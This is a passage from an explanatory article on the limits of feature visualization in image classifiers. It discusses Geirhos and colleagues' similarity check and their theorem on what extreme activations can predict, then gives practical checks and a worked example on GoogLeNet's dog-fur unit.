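The similarity score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise near the end is unsurprising because the search directly raises the logit of the class. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a mismatch in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns, but scores were also low in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes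 natural images.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a generated image can score 0 and still share something with its class. Suppose s is 0.4 and d is 0.3, and that 0.3 of s comes from what all photographs have in common, such as smooth backgrounds, while the other 0.1 comes from the class. A generated lemon could have everything specific to lemons but only two thirds of what photographs have in common. Its correlation would then be about 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which equals d, so its score would be 0.

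Geirhos and colleagues tested part of this objection by recalculating the baselines with less familiar photographs. They used ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the ImageNet classes that networks classify somewhat less accurately, and NINCO, which shows only things outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more alike inside the network than generated images and photographs were, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subjects therefore can't explain the result. But both sets consist of photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that generated images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

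A method that passes the check can still mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic generated image of a cow on grass would activate the same units as those photographs, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What the highest-scoring input can prove

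The second part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. This is more than a real search provides, since it may stop at a local maximum. Geirhos and colleagues ask what that person can predict about the unit's activation for other inputs.

A person can always guess that the activation on an input is halfway between the lowest and highest activations, and this guess is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the person knows only that the function is a neural network, even a trained one. For any rule and any such function, there is another function of the same kind that has the same two extremes but for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

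Two very simple scores for skin patches show the problem, where x1 is roughness and x2 is asymmetry:

score A = 0.99·x1 + 0.01·x2

score B = 0.01·x1 + 0.99·x2

Scores A and B both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). For a smooth but lopsided patch at (0, 1), score A is 0.01 and score B is 0.99. Someone who has seen only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both scores, so they will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. The same problem arises with a single input, for example with the scores x and x³.

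Geirhos and colleagues also consider the easier question of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows when the two extremes guarantee a correct answer.

| What the person knows about the function | Can predict its value | Can tell which extreme is closer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of flat pieces, as in a rectified network | No | No |
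| It never falls when an input rises | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | No | Only if L is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

With one input, only one straight line passes through the two known points, so the person can work out every other value.

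The limit L helps because the activation can't fall far within a short distance of the maximum. Suppose the input runs from 0 to 1, with an activation of 0 at one end and 1 at the other. If L is 1.25, the activation must be above 0.5 for every input above 0.6 and below 0.5 for every input below 0.4, so only the middle fifth is uncertain. If L is 10, the person can be sure only within 0.05 of each end.

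For ordinary image networks, L is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. In the earlier photograph with 120,000 numbers, each derivative of the logit was 0.01 or −0.01, so L must be at least 0.01 × √120,000 ≈ 3.5. If the logit has a range of 20, the guarantee covers only images within a distance of about 2.9 from the maximum. Moving that far changes each number by an average of about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people could hardly see. A robust network would have a smaller L, but L would have to be much smaller for the guarantee to cover a different photograph.

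Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study made predictions from generated images that were much better than chance, and Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this result and the theorem. A person's way of reading the images may work for one unit, but it will fail for another possible unit with the same extremes, and the person can't know in advance which kind they are looking at.

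How much this matters depends on how often training produces the second kind. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks do. The theorem rules out a guarantee for networks in general, but it counts errors on every possible input, including static, while a doctor cares only about pictures of skin. A description based on a generated image may still be right for most real photographs.

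One way forward is to build networks whose units have simpler functions. Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that this would help, using data on how accurately people had predicted the behavior of 84 GoogLeNet units. They started searches from real photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. People did better on units whose gradients changed direction less in the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and accuracy). The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure of straightness showed no relation to accuracy (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

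### How far the criticism reaches

The theorem applies to any method that shows only the extremes, but the layer-by-layer result comes from one method, one network and ten classes. That result also concerns only the last layer, where each unit has a known class, so it is clear which photographs to compare with the generated image. For a hidden feature, someone would first have to decide which photographs belong to it.

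Better priors may help produce images that the network processes more like natural ones. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes Prototype Generation, a method by Tagade and Rumbelow that uses very weak priors with this aim. For the competition, they replaced the logit objective with one based on cosine similarity, because raising the logit tended to hide subtle features behind stronger ones. The competition tested whether people could identify a planted trigger from eight options, so its scores don't measure whether the network processed the images more like natural ones.

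The distribution matching of Görgün and colleagues addresses the problem more directly because it copies the activations of real photographs in five layers. Its images should therefore do better on the check at those layers, but a high score there would be weaker evidence than a high score for a method that never used the activations of real photographs. Distribution matching also discards positions within each channel, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compare activations position by position, so even images that match the distributions perfectly might not score highly.

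Another test suggests that recent models still give high scores to some unnatural images. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes white images with a few optimised marks that a model rates as very similar to a target, although people see no resemblance. The researchers gradually blended each marked image into a real image of the target. The similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered, which suggests that the marks are not a faint version of the real object. However, blending also fades the marks and produces an unnatural mixture. Blending two real images of the same target would show how much of the drop comes from blending alone.

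Running the network once is enough to confirm that a particular input produces a particular activation, and neither the check nor the theorem affects this more limited claim. If a small patch in a generated image makes the network call a bus an ostrich, the network does make that mistake on that image, whatever route the activations took. But an image that activates a unit doesn't necessarily show what the unit detects in photographs.

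Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods, including real examples. They also showed that someone who controls a network can falsify its generated images while barely changing its behaviour on real photographs, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on such images.

### Checks for a generated example

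A person with access to the network and a collection of real inputs can test for several kinds of error.

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Run the search from several random starts | The image shows only a local optimum |
| Repeat the search with two different priors | A prior supplied part of the content |
| Compare the activation with its range on real data | The input is far more extreme than real ones |
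| Look at real examples at several activation levels | The image leaves out other forms of the feature |
| Predict the activations of unseen inputs | The description is plausible but wrong |

For the first check, keeping all the results is better than keeping only the highest. If six searches end on fur with an activation near 10 and three end on car bodies with an activation near 8, the unit may respond to both. Even if every search ends on the same kind of image, the unit may also respond to others, so some searches add a term that rewards variety.

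The two priors in the second check should have different weaknesses, so a weak prior and a strong one make a good pair. For example, content that appears with both a frequency penalty and a generator is more likely to come from the network. Two generators trained on the same photographs would be a poor pair, because both might add grass to every image of a cow.

A generated image can be valid even if its activation is far above the real range, but the feature may look different at normal levels. Suppose the highest activation in a collection of real images is 5 and the generated image reaches 15. The search can be run again, this time minimizing the squared difference between the activation and 5. If the content changes, the first image shows how the unit behaves at activations that real data never reaches.

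Real examples can also mislead, even though they pass the layer-by-layer check automatically. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can have the same top ten inputs and differ elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues note that a strict cut-off tends to select examples that only just pass it, so a slightly different cut-off can change which examples people see. On simulated two-dimensional data, they compared a cut-off with their own method, which gives inputs more weight as their activation rises. When they raised the target average from 7 to 7.08, the probability of any event under the selected distribution changed by at most 0.035 with the cut-off and 0.019 with the weighting, so both shifts were small. Taking random examples from several bands of activation avoids relying on a single cut-off.

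For the last check, the person should write down the predictions before running the network. With 20 new photographs, half of which strongly activate the unit, someone who guesses each time has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. The photographs should include some with moderate activations, since people can often tell the extremes apart without understanding the feature. Some should also show one thing without another that usually accompanies it. For the unit that responds to grass, photographs of a cow in a car park and an empty meadow would expose the mistake that the layer-by-layer check missed.

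### A worked case: dog heads or fur

In *Feature Visualization*, the first image generated for the dog-fur unit (unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer "mixed4a") suggested "the top of a dog's head". A more varied set included some images with no eyes, so "fur" was the better description.

A person could check more directly how much the eyes matter by filling them in with the surrounding texture and running the network again. If the activation hardly falls, the eyes contributed little. They may have been produced because they raised the activation slightly or because the search had reached a local optimum.

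The second prior could easily mislead someone here, because a generator trained on photographs would tend to put fur on a whole dog, where fur usually appears. If its image showed a dog's head while a search with weaker priors showed only fur, the head would probably have come from the generator. The person would next compare the activations of these images with the highest activation on real photographs. If the generated images' activations were much higher, the person would repeat the search at a normal activation level to see whether it still produced fur.

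The real photographs that activated the unit broadly support "fur", but they include the spoon, which only resembles fur. The unit may therefore respond to fine texture in certain colours, whatever the object is. The three descriptions lead to different predictions for new photographs:

| New photograph | "Top of a dog's head" | "Fur" | "Fine texture in a fur-like colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog's flank, head out of view | Weak | Strong | Strong |
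| Smooth white china dog's head | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Brown wood with a fine, wavy grain | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| The same flank, recoloured blue | Weak | Strong | Weak |

If the flank and the wood activate the unit strongly but the china head and the blue flank don't, only the third description fits. If the blue flank also activates the unit strongly, none of the three fits, and the person should try "fine, wavy texture of any colour" on a new set of photographs. One photograph of each kind isn't enough, because the china head might fail to activate the unit for some other reason, such as its lighting. Ten of each, including some with other textures such as grass and carpet, would give a more reliable answer.
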